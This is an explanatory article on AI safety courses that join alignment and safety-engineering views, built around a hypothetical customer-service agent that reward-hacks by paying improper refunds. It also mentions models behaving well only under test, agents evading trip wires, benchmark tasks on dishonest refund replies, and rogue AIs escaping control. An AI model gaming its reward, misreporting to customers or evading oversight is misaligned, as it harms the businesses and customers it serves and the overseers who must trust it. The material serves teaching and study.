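# Course designs that combine system-level and agent-level views of AI safety

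## Two ways of explaining an AI failure

AI safety courses teach how AI systems come to cause harm and what people can do about it. They draw on two fields that developed largely separately. Alignment researchers, who work within machine learning, study how to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Safety engineers work in an older field, which grew out of work on aircraft, chemical plants and ferries, and study how machines, people and organisations together produce accidents.

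The *agent-level view* explains a failure by what developers trained a model to pursue, what the model learned and how it behaves. The *system-level view* explains it by how people, organisations, software, rules and incentives interact, with the model as one part. Engineers call this combination of technology, people, institutions and practices a *sociotechnical system*.

Some universities and training organisations now teach both views in one course. Depending on how the course is organised, students may learn to apply both views to the same problem, or may be left with two vocabularies they cannot connect. Even a small failure can have very different system-level and agent-level explanations.

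### A refund agent that pays too much

A hypothetical online shop puts a language model in charge of its customer chat. The model works as an AI agent, which means that it takes actions, such as looking up orders and issuing refunds, as well as writing replies. Shop policy allows refunds for lost parcels and for unopened goods returned within 30 days. In its third month, with no hack or software crash, the agent refunds several hundred customers who signed for their parcels and kept the goods.

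Someone who takes the agent-level view starts with training. Suppose the developers rewarded the model for high customer ratings at the end of the chat and for customers not returning with the same complaint within a week, both of which were easy to measure. A refund improves both measures, and neither depends on the refund policy, so over many thousands of training conversations the model learns to give refunds regardless of the policy. Alignment researchers call this *reward hacking*, scoring well on the training or test measure without doing what the measure's designers wanted it to capture. The fix is to change the reward, add training examples of polite refusals, and test the model against pushy customers before release.

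A system-level explanation starts with the refund tool, which pays any claim up to $500 without checking the courier's delivery record. Two staff members review a sample of chats, but their screen shows the customer's rating but not the order, so the improper refunds look like the agent's best work. The support manager has a quarterly target for repeat sales, while refunds come out of the budget of another department, which sees only a monthly total. On this view, no part of the system malfunctioned. The shop was in a hazardous state from the first day (a *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to a loss if conditions are unfavourable), and the loss occurred once enough customers found out that claims weren't checked. The fixes are a lower cap, a tool that blocks payment when the courier has a signature on file, and a better screen for the reviewers.

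Both explanations are true, but acting on only one leaves part of the problem unfixed. If a shop only retrains its model, the next model can still misuse the tool. Limiting only how much the tool can pay out leaves a model that will promise customers money they can't receive.

Researchers have built tests around similar problems. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of failures that arise when agents carry memories between tasks, includes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost packages and extends them to customers who signed for the goods. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has a support task in which a large refund needs approval from Finance, but no such approval exists. The agent fails if it promises the refund or tells the customer that it has passed the request on. In another task, the operator instructs the agent to tell customers that a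 refused refund "is with Finance". Both tasks judge the agent's reply, which is an agent-level measure. But the missing approval route and the dishonest instruction are facts about the company, and training the agent cannot create the route.

Something similar happened in a real shop in 2025, when the AI developer Anthropic let a modified version of its Claude model run a small store in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) reported that employees had goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At first, Anthropic expected improvement to come partly from a better set-up and partly from more intelligent models. The second phase went better financially. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the company gave most of the credit to procedures and tools, such as inventory lists with purchase prices and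 a rule that the agent must research a price before quoting one. This supports the system-level account only weakly, because models were also improving fast in the months between the two phases.

### Alignment research and the wrong objective

The agent-level vocabulary owes much to a 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues). It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when developers specify the wrong objective function (the formula a system learns to maximise), take too little care over the learning process, or make other implementation errors.

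"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the process things go wrong, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as its example. First, the designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may shut its eyes. Second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so the robot has to learn from easily checked signs such as visible dirt. Third, the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or it may apply habits learned in the office on a factory floor. The factory case is an example of *distributional shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

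Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives have general causes, and so are more than one designer's mistake to fix. One cause is Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions stops doing so when a system optimises hard for that measure. For example, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may be a fair sign of how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. That these causes are general is the best argument for the agent-level view, because a training method that stopped models from chasing approval would help every shop that uses them, whereas a refund cap protects only one.

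*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces later lines of work back to the 2016 agenda, among them interpretability (examining a model's internal mechanisms) and AI control (constraining harmful behaviour).

### Safety engineering and Leveson's lessons

The system-level vocabulary comes mainly from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) applies systems theory to events as different as the friendly-fire loss of a US Black Hawk helicopter and the contamination of a Canadian town's water supply. Her argument depends on distinguishing reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something behaves as specified over time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents, which she defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that reliably makes chemicals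 is still unsafe if it releases toxins over its neighbours.

*Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. But the first officer had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to schedule, as was common practice. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light, and the open car deck let the water run to one side. A sister ship had once sailed to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived safely. The people who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable each made reasonable decisions based on what they knew, but none of them could see how those decisions would combine.

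*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) extends seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The last column below applies them to the invented shop.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's implication for AI | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system | A model that almost never errs still sits behind a tool that pays unchecked claims |
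| Accidents involve the entire sociotechnical system, and chains of events cannot describe them | Put constraints on the parts and on their interactions | "The model misread an order" opens the inquiry and does not close it |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Model the process that the AI system controls | A low rate of bad refunds tells nobody which refunds must never happen |
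| Operator error is a product of the environment | Align the mental models of designers, operators and affected people | Reviewers approve bad refunds because their screen shows only ratings |
| Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include software and its suppliers in the hazard analysis | The tool has no bugs, but nobody wrote down what it must refuse |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Keep up audits, investigations and reporting | In the holiday rush the reviewers read fewer chats |
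| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a culture in which people can report and learn | A clerk notices odd refunds and keeps quiet until the sales season ends |

In Dobbe's version of the third lesson, a controller, human or automated, needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. The refund agent has the power to act but lacks the observation it needs, because it never sees the courier's record. Leveson's method for finding such gaps, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for hazards in how controllers direct a process. Dobbe applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-classification system. By his account, the system had the power to act, since it informed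 decisions about families, but it relied on illegitimate inputs and had no safeguards and no model of how those decisions affected people. He also warns against expecting these strategies to apply to AI in a straightforward way, because the flexibility of AI systems makes a good process model hard to write.

### Where the two views conflict

Dobbe objects that *Concrete Problems* frames safety problems mostly in terms of the model's objective, data and parameters. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) checked the original paper's vocabulary against real incidents. They concluded that it captures a range of them, but that a full understanding needs a wider, sociotechnical framing. Dobbe takes the example of predictive policing from that work. Developers can reduce the measured bias in a model's output, but if officers keep over-policing the same neighbourhoods,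 the arrests they make there become the next round of training data.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make this point most strongly in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy). They treat benchmark scores, robustness and alignment as properties of a component that are necessary for responsible design but cannot establish safety on their own. The hazards they identify include constant time pressure, misaligned incentives and standards that are easy to game.

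Few alignment researchers would dispute that alignment alone is not enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda limited to technical research, emphasizes that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. The main disagreement is over whether they are necessary. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, sides with Leveson, arguing that aviation can safely use AI weather models that are sometimes wrong because new measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes.

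That argument works where the surroundings can absorb a component's errors. Amodei and colleagues had already described a case where they might not. Developers can plant trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that expose an agent that exploits them, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and cheat somewhere else. A weather model does not do this. Kroll and colleagues reject the study of risk from hypothetical future AI because they think it draws attention away from real systems, so the two camps disagree about which machines matter as well as about method. A teacher who presents the views as simply complementary leaves out that dispute.

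Some failures can be explained in both ways. Kroll and colleagues describe a US health-care model whose developers used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend less for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues classify this as an organisation's poor perception of risk, but in the terms of *Concrete Problems* it is just as clearly a wrong objective function.

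### Words that look alike

Students who read both literatures will find the same words used with different meanings, partly because the researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were within one camp. The camps, "safety" and "ethics", only roughly match the agent-level and system-level views, and half of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record. Still, the gap is wide enough for meanings to diverge.

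*Specification* and *safety constraint* are the two terms most likely to mislead. In alignment research, a specification is the objective that developers give the model, and it fails when it doesn't match what they intended. A safety constraint, in Leveson's sense, limits the acceptable ways of reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. *STPA Introduction*, a set of slides by Thomas (2020), gives the form "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E", where CMD stands for a command. For the shop, one such constraint is that the agent shall not issue a refund when the courier has a signature on file.

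An actual training reward shows the difference. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) contains a reward for a customer-support agent with this shape:

$$R = \min(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7c) + r)\cdot(0.4 + 0.6(1 - v))$$

Here *p* is the answer's precision, *c* its effective coverage, *r* an additional term and *v* the severity of its rule violations. In the worst case, *v* = 1, the last factor falls to 0.4, so an otherwise perfect answer still earns 0.4. With *r* at zero, a precise answer that breaks no rule but has no effective coverage earns 0.3. This training signal penalizes violations, but it lets an answer's other qualities partly make up for them, and a safety constraint allows no such trade-off. Someone other than the trainer has to enforce the constraint, through the tool, the reviewers or the law.

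Alignment researchers also use the term "safety constraints". The review *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) counts 32 papers that define alignment in terms of such constraints. In those papers, the term mostly means that a model refuses harmful requests or completes them safely, even under adversarial prompting.

*Reliability* and *robustness* sound similar but describe different properties. Reliability in Leveson's sense always refers to assumed operating conditions, so brakes have not failed if the driver uses them too late. Robustness to distributional shift concerns what happens when conditions change. Amodei and colleagues ask that a model often perform well on unfamiliar inputs and recognise when it is performing badly. A refund agent could be reliable with ordinary customers but fail with skilled liars. It could also be robust with both and still be unsafe because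 it consistently follows a bad policy.

The meaning of *accident* differs too. Amodei and colleagues use the word for the system's harmful behaviour, while Leveson uses it for the loss. The shop's accident is therefore either the agent's habit of paying or the missing money, and an improper refund that the bank happens to block counts only under the first definition. The agent's role also changes with the meaning of *control*. The refund agent is the controller in a system-safety diagram, but in AI control research it is what must be controlled. There are even different versions of the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the version that frontier AI developers have adopted for departing from the older practice.

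### Judging a course

*Coherence* here means how far a course lets students apply both views to the same problem. The three questions used to judge it are this reference's own, and nobody has tested whether courses that do well on them produce better students.

1. Does one idea, diagram or case recur through all parts of the course? If the refund agent appears in the week on reward hacking and again in the week on organisations, students have something to hang both explanations on.
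2. Does any graded work need both views? An essay on the shop's incentives and a coding exercise on reward functions can each earn full marks from a student who has understood half the course.
3. Do the teachers spell out where the two views agree and where they conflict? Students who have only heard that both matter will not know what to do when one points to retraining and the other to a smaller budget for the tool.

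Readers can answer the second question, and often the first, from a syllabus. The third usually depends on what happens in class, which a syllabus seldom records. None of the answers measures learning, so a course's stated aims, its students' reports and any measured results have to be kept separate.

Existing courses combine the two views in four main ways. Some are organised by level of analysis, moving from the single model to the organisation and then to society. Some teach technical and societal topics in separate modules. Some are built on risk pathways, with students tracing the steps from a cause to a serious harm and looking for places to stop the sequence. Others start from real incidents. In the classroom exercise in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023), for example, students looked up real cases and recorded what anyone had done about them,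 though in several instances they could only write "unclear".

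## Ordering a course by level: the Center for AI Safety's two courses

Ordering a course by level of analysis, from the single model up to society, works well for teaching both views because students learn how a model goes wrong before they ask who deployed it where it could do damage. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation led by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, has made two courses that work roughly this way. The first, from 2022, is for people who can already train a neural network, and it puts system-level lectures before and after a technical core. The second, a textbook and online course from 2024, assumes no technical knowledge and moves up one level at a time.

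### Introduction to ML Safety

Hendrycks worked for eight months on *Introduction to ML Safety*, a seven-section course on machine learning (ML) safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, it is for people who know machine learning and want to do experimental safety research, and it does not assume they already worry about AI ending humanity.

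| Section | Lectures | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | Written, programming |
| Hazard analysis | Risk decomposition; accident models; black swans | Written |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness | Written, programming |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; Trojans; emergent behaviour | Written, two programming |
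| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion; machine ethics | Written, programming |
| Systemic safety | ML for decision-making; ML for cyberdefence; cooperative AI | None listed |
| Existential risk | Arguments; possible hazards; balance of safety and capabilities; human-AI coevolution; review | Final reflection |

Black swans are extreme events without precedent. A Trojan is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The lectures on power aversion and coevolution were not yet available when the course opened.

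The system-level material is in the hazard analysis section near the start and partly in the systemic safety section near the end. The Center for AI Safety chose to start from lessons that had held across many industries because, it reasoned, nobody knows how closely AI safety resembles any one older problem, such as making cars or planes safer. The three sections in between are about models. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour acceptable in abnormal or hostile conditions, monitoring research aims to find hazards before they grow, and alignment research aims to reduce the hazards that come from a model pursuing the wrong goals.

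### The risk equation

The course ties these research areas together with a formula from disaster planning. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the textbook behind the later course, writes it out as a sum over hazardous events *h*:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{h} P(h)\times\text{severity}(h)\times\text{exposure}(h)\times\text{vulnerability}(h)$$

Hendrycks illustrates the formula with a wet floor. *P* is how likely someone who walks on it is to fall, which depends on how slippery it is. Severity depends on how hard the floor is, exposure on how many people cross it and how long it stays wet, and vulnerability on the age and bone density of whoever falls. The first two factors make up the hazard level, and the other two describe the people at risk. A common extension divides the result by the ability to cope, such as the quality of medical care after the fall. If nobody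 can recover from an event, that divisor is close to zero and the risk grows without limit, which lets the formula cover human extinction. Hendrycks uses the formula mainly to show that raising any factor raises the risk and that bringing any factor to zero removes it. He does not offer it as rigorous mathematics.

The 2022 course combines probability and severity into one factor, hazard, and matches each factor to an area of research. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety is not matched to a factor. In the textbook it covers whatever surrounds the AI system, such as the information security that keeps a dangerous system from people who would misuse it.

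The refund agent from the online shop shows how this works, and where it starts to strain. Suppose that in one month 400 customers who signed for their parcels ask for their money back (exposure). The agent pays half of these claims (probability 0.5), and the average claim is 120 dollars (severity). The shop recovers a tenth of what it wrongly pays, so it bears nine tenths of the loss (vulnerability 0.9). The numbers are invented, and they give

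$$0.5\times 120\times 400\times 0.9 = 21{,}600$$

dollars a month. The shop can now compare fixes.

| Fix | What changes | Monthly loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 21,600 |
| Retrain the agent | It pays one bad claim in ten | 4,320 |
| Add a detector | Half the bad claims go to a clerk, who refuses them | 10,800 |
| Retrain and add the detector | Both of the above | 2,160 |
| Let the refund tool check the courier's record | Two bad claims in a hundred still go through | 864 |

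Retraining is alignment work and the detector is monitoring, and both fit the categories the course gives them. Robustness is harder to place. An agent that skilled liars cannot persuade pays fewer bad claims, which lowers the probability, yet the course puts robustness under vulnerability. In the wet-floor example, vulnerability describes the person who falls, but in the AI version it means the model's weakness to attack. The courier check, which anyone with a system-level view would try first, has no obvious place in the course, because it changes a tool and a procedure, while the systemic safety lectures are about using AI for forecasting, cyberdefence and cooperation. So the equation is good for comparing fixes, but it gives students little help in seeing which fixes are up to the model's developers and which are up to the people who run the shop.

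Hendrycks and Leveson also define *hazard* differently. Hendrycks means a source of danger, such as a flammable gas or a rapidly changing environment, while Leveson means a state of the whole system. A student who moves from one definition to the other will list different hazards.

### Swiss cheese and bow ties

The lecture on accident models adds a second frame, the *Swiss cheese model*, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese and each weakness is a hole. An accident happens only when holes line up through every slice, so adding slices or shrinking holes makes an accident less likely. The course's opening slides present systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment as four such slices.

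Hendrycks connects the slices to a measure of reliability. If a system works with probability *p*, its "nines" are

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. Suppose that fine-tuning makes a model refuse 90% of harmful requests, that an artificial conscience stops 90% of the harmful actions that remain, and that AI watchdogs catch 90% of the rest. One case in a thousand gets past all three, which is three nines. That sum depends on the layers failing independently. If the watchdogs share a blind spot with the conscience and miss exactly the cases it misses, they add nothing, and one case in a hundred gets through. Hendrycks gives a related warning about layers that interfere with each other: someone who avoids infection by avoiding people may end up with a weaker immune system.

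The *bow tie model* puts the accident in the middle. Measures that make it less likely go on the left, and measures that limit the harm go on the right. For a rock climber, the accident is a fall, so chalk on the hands goes on the left and a cushioned floor goes on the right. Hendrycks draws a bow tie for *proxy gaming*, his name for reward hacking. To make it less likely, developers limit the AI's power and its drive to seek more, and to limit the harm, they use anomaly detectors that spot the behaviour so that operators can step in early.

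The lecture also covers STAMP, Leveson's accident model and the basis of STPA, as a way to analyze accidents that do not result from a linear chain of causes and effects.

### What one participant could not connect

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a review by an engineer from the oil and gas industry who had some experience of safety work and none of machine learning, which is nearly the ideal background for the course's system-level half. The engineer valued the practical framework and found the accident models a great overview of methods that industry uses, but struggled to see how many of the parts fitted into the course's sections or into ML safety as a whole.

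Most of the detailed complaints are about how the parts of the course fit together. In the risk equation, "exposure" means being subject to a hazard, whereas monitoring "exposes" a hazard by revealing it. The engineer also could not tell robustness from alignment, since a model whose goals carried over reliably from training to use would seem to be aligned already. The course did not specify which hazard the equation was supposed to measure. The engineer suggested a "misaligned proxy goal", which is a sensible agent-level answer.

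The systemic safety section puzzled them most. They asked whether ML safety meant protecting people from misaligned systems or protecting systems from hackers, and could not see why a lecture on cyberdefence belonged in the course. Thomas Woodside, who helped make the course, replied that a responsible developer's models might be stolen and used irresponsibly, which could contribute to a misalignment crisis. This is a good answer, and the course itself needed to make this link between the two views.

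The engineer also thought the bow tie was wrong because detection belonged on the left. A wet-floor alarm doesn't make a fall less harmful, but it may lead someone to mop the floor. Woodside answered that anomaly detection could stop people from using an AI system in situations where it would be dangerous, which if anything supports the engineer. In the textbook, Hendrycks kept detection on the right because operators who notice reward hacking early can limit the damage. Both placements can be right, depending on which event is in the middle. If the accident is the shop's first improper refund, a detector limits the losses that follow. If the accident is the shop's bankruptcy, the same detector helps to prevent it. Students could learn a good deal from arguing about this. The engineer also pointed out that if the accident kills everyone, there is nothing to put on the right-hand side.

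As for STAMP, the engineer agreed that it captures what the simpler models miss, but found that the course never used it again.

The engineer wrote the review about a month after the course opened, with some chapters unfinished. They had watched the videos and browsed the review questions without a class or a teacher, and they asked readers to treat the objections as a record of how a participant might misunderstand the material. Such a record is useful for judging the course's coherence, although it comes from one person.

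### What the 2022 trial measured

More students took the course through ML Safety Scholars, a summer programme mostly for undergraduates that the Center ran in 2022. Woodside (2022), in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, reports that 63 students finished and 41 dropped out. The ten-week programme began with machine learning and deep learning, set aside three weeks for *Introduction to ML Safety*, and ended with an optional project. The deep learning part was harder than planned, so by his estimate students spent about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three.

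All 63 graduates filled in an anonymous survey, which was required for their final stipend. In it, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety a more important problem, and one said the opposite. The group was already sympathetic, as 90% had had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. The survey leaves out everyone who quit. Woodside concluded from exam results and written responses to readings that students had "some grasp" of the safety material. He tested possible predictors of grades, including earlier participation in an AI safety reading group, and found no significant correlation, but with so few graduates he could easily have missed a real effect.

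The discussions went badly. The programme had too few teaching assistants to lead small groups, so students went into breakout rooms without a facilitator, and some reported that the others had their cameras off and nobody talked. Woodside decided to hold future discussions only with a designated facilitator. He also wished he had included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk. His results cover engagement, workload and attitudes, but not whether a student could explain the same failure at both the system level and the agent level.

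The Center for AI Safety ran the course again as an eight-week virtual programme from 12 June to 14 August, and its *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* still described the course as preparation for careers in empirical research.

### The 2024 textbook, level by level

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) announced a textbook for readers without technical knowledge and an accompanying online course. The first chapter describes four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race between companies or states, organisational failures, and rogue AIs that escape human control. The second explains how current AI works. The ordering by level starts in the third chapter. Reward hacking recurs in the third, fourth and fifth chapters, so readers can see what each level adds.

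In the chapter on single-agent safety, Hendrycks treats reward hacking as a problem with one model and its training. He looks for remedies mostly inside the model, such as tools that reveal its inner workings and training that makes it harder to fool. He ends by warning that developers do not know how to instil values reliably, cannot predict what future systems will do, and cannot fully trust their tests, because a system may learn to behave well only during tests.

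The next chapter, on safety engineering, covers everything around the model that might stop or lessen the failure. Hendrycks applies the risk equation to reward hacking. Developers can reduce exposure by watching for odd behaviour, and reduce the hazard by giving the AI a better goal or less power to do damage. They can reduce vulnerability by using more accurate proxies and more robust models, or by depending less on AI. Depending less on AI changes nothing in the model, and a student who had read only the previous chapter would be unlikely to think of it. The same is true of the principle of least privilege, which gives each agent only the access it needs for its task. In the shop, that could mean a refund tool with a low cap.

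Halfway through the chapter, Hendrycks turns to the limits of the tools he has been using. He explains that safety engineers largely regard the Swiss cheese model, the bow tie and similar tools as too simple, because they reduce an accident to a chain of events. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed in 1999 although each part worked as its designers intended. Its sensors mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for a landing, and the software cut the engines too soon. Hendrycks uses a crowded party to show what a broader analysis would look for. The host can tell guests who spilled drinks last year to be careful, a fix at the "sharp end", or hire a bigger room, a fix at the "blunt end". For AI developers, the blunt end includes regulation, competition, the cost of safety measures and an organisation's safety culture.

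The fifth chapter, on complex systems, adds the question of how systems react over time. Hendrycks cites a study in which reward hacking appeared suddenly at a certain model size, with the proxy score rising steeply as performance on the intended task fell. Societies also react to policies. When Mexico City restricted driving by number plate in 1989, emissions fell at first but then rose above their earlier level, because people bought second cars that were often older and dirtier.

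The same kind of reaction undermines the calculation for the shop. Suppose that everyone who makes a bad claim tries again the next month, and that each one who gets paid brings a friend. If the agent pays half of all bad claims, 400 claims in the first month become 600 in the second, 900 in the third, and about 3,040 in the sixth. If retraining cuts the payment rate to one in ten, there are about 640 in the sixth month. Retraining cuts the loss fivefold in the first month, as the equation predicted, but about 24-fold in the sixth, because exposure depends on the agent's behaviour. Students who treat the four factors as independent will miss this effect, which is the best reason for teaching the fifth chapter after the fourth.

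The sixth chapter, on beneficial AI and machine ethics, returns to the question of which goals and values to give an AI system, drawing on law, fairness, economics and theories of wellbeing. The subject is reasonable, but a student following the levels has to go from society back down to the single system and then up again.

The chapter on collective action problems uses game theory to explain why organisations that know how to be safer may still not do it. Suppose two firms sell refund agents, and each can either spend a month testing for reward hacking or release immediately. Each earns 3 if both test and 2 if both release. If only one releases, it earns 5 and its rival earns 1. Whatever the rival does, a firm earns more by releasing (5 against 3, or 2 against 1), so both release and both earn less than if they had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Hendrycks covers at length.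 Both firms in this example have the knowledge and a good safety team, so the lessons of the earlier chapters would not help.

Governance, the last level, concerns the people who can change those payoffs. Hendrycks covers companies' internal structure, national regulation, international agreements and control over computing power. Liability for harm is one of the national tools. If a court makes any firm that skips the test pay 3, releasing without testing earns 2 against a rival that tests and −1 against a rival that does not, so testing now has the higher payoff in both cases. Each chapter so far has widened the set of people who could have prevented the bad refunds, from the trainer to the shop's managers to the legislature.

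### The joints between levels

A ladder of this kind depends on how well its rungs connect, and the textbook has both good joints and loose ones.

The best example is a scenario that appears twice. In the first chapter, in a section on connections between risks, Hendrycks imagines a race that leads a company to spend less on information security. Someone steals or leaks its model, and a malicious user gets hold of it. The story joins three of his four sources of risk, but readers don't yet have the tools to analyse it. He tells it again at the end of the safety engineering discussion, after introducing Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure", the idea that small and individually reasonable changes add up to a dangerous state. By then students can name the mechanism and ask where someone might have interrupted it.

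Systemic safety fits the ordering by level least well. It is a section of the single-agent chapter, although Hendrycks says it deals with factors outside the AI. The section covers using AI to defend society by finding software flaws, detecting epidemics early and checking facts. He adds that ventilation or stocks of protective equipment might be worth more than any AI tool. In the next chapter the term covers the AI's wider surroundings, including inequality and mental health, and a few pages later "systemic factors" are the organisational pressures behind accidents. Among these he lists technosolutionism, the habit of fixing social problems by adding technology. A student could fairly ask whether the earlier section was an example of it. Hendrycks's view that technology should be judged by how it works in the whole system could help answer this, but he leaves readers to work out the answer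 themselves.

A good teacher can find other connections in the book. Hendrycks describes a system that ranks advertisements by clicks as an example of feedback. An advertisement at the top of the page gets more clicks because of its position, so a system that underestimates this effect keeps a mediocre one there. He uses the case to explain why some accidents have no single root cause. It fits the chapter on single agents equally well, because the system uses clicks as a proxy for relevance and the proxy fails. This makes it one of the book's best examples for teaching both explanations of one failure.

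The engineer's complaint about STAMP still applies. Hendrycks explains the model over several pages, including the organisational safety structure and the process models that operators need, but he does not use it to analyse an AI system. He analyses reward hacking with the risk equation and with the bow tie model, which he calls too simple a few pages later, but not with the systemic methods he prefers. Students therefore learn those methods mostly as theory.

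Part of the explanation may be how Hendrycks wrote the book. He describes it as "skimmable and somewhat modular", so that readers can choose their chapters. Each chapter therefore has to make sense without depending heavily on the one before.

### Assignments, projects and results

The online course that started in July 2024 took about five hours a week, with nine weeks of small-group discussion followed by a four-week personal project. Facilitators supported the discussions, as Woodside had recommended after the trial two years earlier. The online edition, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, keeps the eight chapters in the same order and adds seven appendices. Its site still invites readers to join the course.

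The site also has quizzes, discussion questions and review questions with model answers. The questions on the risk equation, in *Risk Decomposition*, use the example of a car on an icy road. Students write the two-factor version of the equation and then name one measure for each part of the longer version. The model answers are grit on the road to lower the hazard, fewer journeys to lower exposure, and a seat belt to lower vulnerability. The exercise tests the definitions well, but it leaves out the difficulty the engineer could not resolve, which only arises when someone has to say what exposure and vulnerability mean for a language model.

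The projects are a better guide to what students do with the material. In the spring 2025 cohort, the organisers highlighted Devina Jain's *From Scores to Trust*, a rubric for how much confidence benchmarks deserve, Joseph Chiarenzelli's *Empowering Insiders to Ensure AI Safety*, and Alexander Golubski's *Trained in China 2030*, on the centralisation of computing power. The best projects of the summer 2025 cohort were Marshall Jiang's *Gauss-Newton Under Adversarial Attacks* and Sachit Malik's *AgentGraph*, on detecting attacks that hijack multi-agent systems. Judging by titles alone, the projects vary widely, but most seem to address only one level. That is natural when students choose their own topics and prizes tend to go to focused work. This course seems to have no retrospective like Woodside's, so there are no exam results or survey answers to compare with the titles.

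### How coherent are the two courses?

On the first of the three questions, whether something recurs throughout, both courses do fairly well on paper. The 2022 course presents its four research areas once as factors in an equation and again as slices of cheese, but systemic safety is only a slice, so the two pictures don't match. Judging by the engineer's review, students need a recurring frame in which they can place new topics. Reward hacking works better for this in the textbook, because each chapter from the third to the fifth changes what a reader would do about it. A teacher could easily extend it through the last two chapters with examples like the two firms above.

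Neither course clearly requires graded work that draws on both views. Each programming assignment in *Introduction to ML Safety* belongs to a single technical section, and hazard analysis has a separate written assignment. Students could combine the two views in the closing reflection, where they review the course and weigh the arguments for themselves, but they could also write only about models. The textbook course's projects leave students the same choice. The simplest fix would be to require students to explain what the bow tie diagram for reward hacking leaves out, with reference to the people who run the system.

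The third question concerns the conflict between the two views, and Hendrycks is more forthright about it than many authors. He treats AI safety as a special case of safety engineering, and he objects to the phrase "solving the alignment problem" because it suggests that someone could bring the risk to zero. He also argues that broad measures, including social ones, may do more than narrow technical research. Students who read this after the single-agent chapter know that the two approaches compete for attention and money, and which one Hendrycks favors. The textbook concentrates on catastrophe and leaves most present-day harms to other books, which Hendrycks says cover them well. It does not tell students that this choice of subject is disputed, or present the objection that Kroll and colleagues raise to the study of hypothetical future AI. Hendrycks would presumably reply that ongoing harms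 and existential risks worsen each other, but in the textbook he uses that claim to argue for a broader approach to catastrophic risk, not to defend his choice of subject.

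## System-safety courses that treat the AI agent as a controller

Some engineering schools build whole courses on STAMP, an accident model that Hendrycks's textbook covers only as theory. Students learn hazard analysis on aircraft, trains and a recalled drug, and study AI late in the course, as another controller that can direct a process badly. The clearest example is the University of Toronto's *System-Theoretic Accident and Risk Analysis* (APS1101), a seven-week course that Julian Lebenhaft offered in July and August 2026.

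### Ten topics, two of them on AI

Lebenhaft starts with how technology has changed the causes of accidents since the 1950s. He then reviews the traditional chain-of-events models and contrasts them with the idea that safety is a control problem. Students apply STAMP to the 2004 recall of the drug Vioxx and use system dynamics, a way of modelling change over time, to trace how an organisation moves from a safe state to an unsafe one. In the next three topics, they see STPA used on aviation and rail, on the people who operate automated parking, and on software, where they combine it with automated checks of a program's possible states.

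AI becomes the subject in the ninth topic, "Causal pathways to AI loss of control", where students use a simple model of a control system to look for ways people might lose control of an AI system. In the tenth, they use STPA to write safety requirements for an AI-controlled drone, then search for situations in which the drone violates them.

Two of the lecture topics cover AI as a hazard, but no listed assignment requires students to analyse loss of control itself. Half the grade is for a project in which the whole class explores whether STPA could help to prevent and mitigate natural disasters, with Hurricane Katrina as the example. The other half is for two term papers, one on the meaning of risk and the psychological, organisational and political factors behind major disasters, and the other on using frontier AI to help with an STPA analysis.

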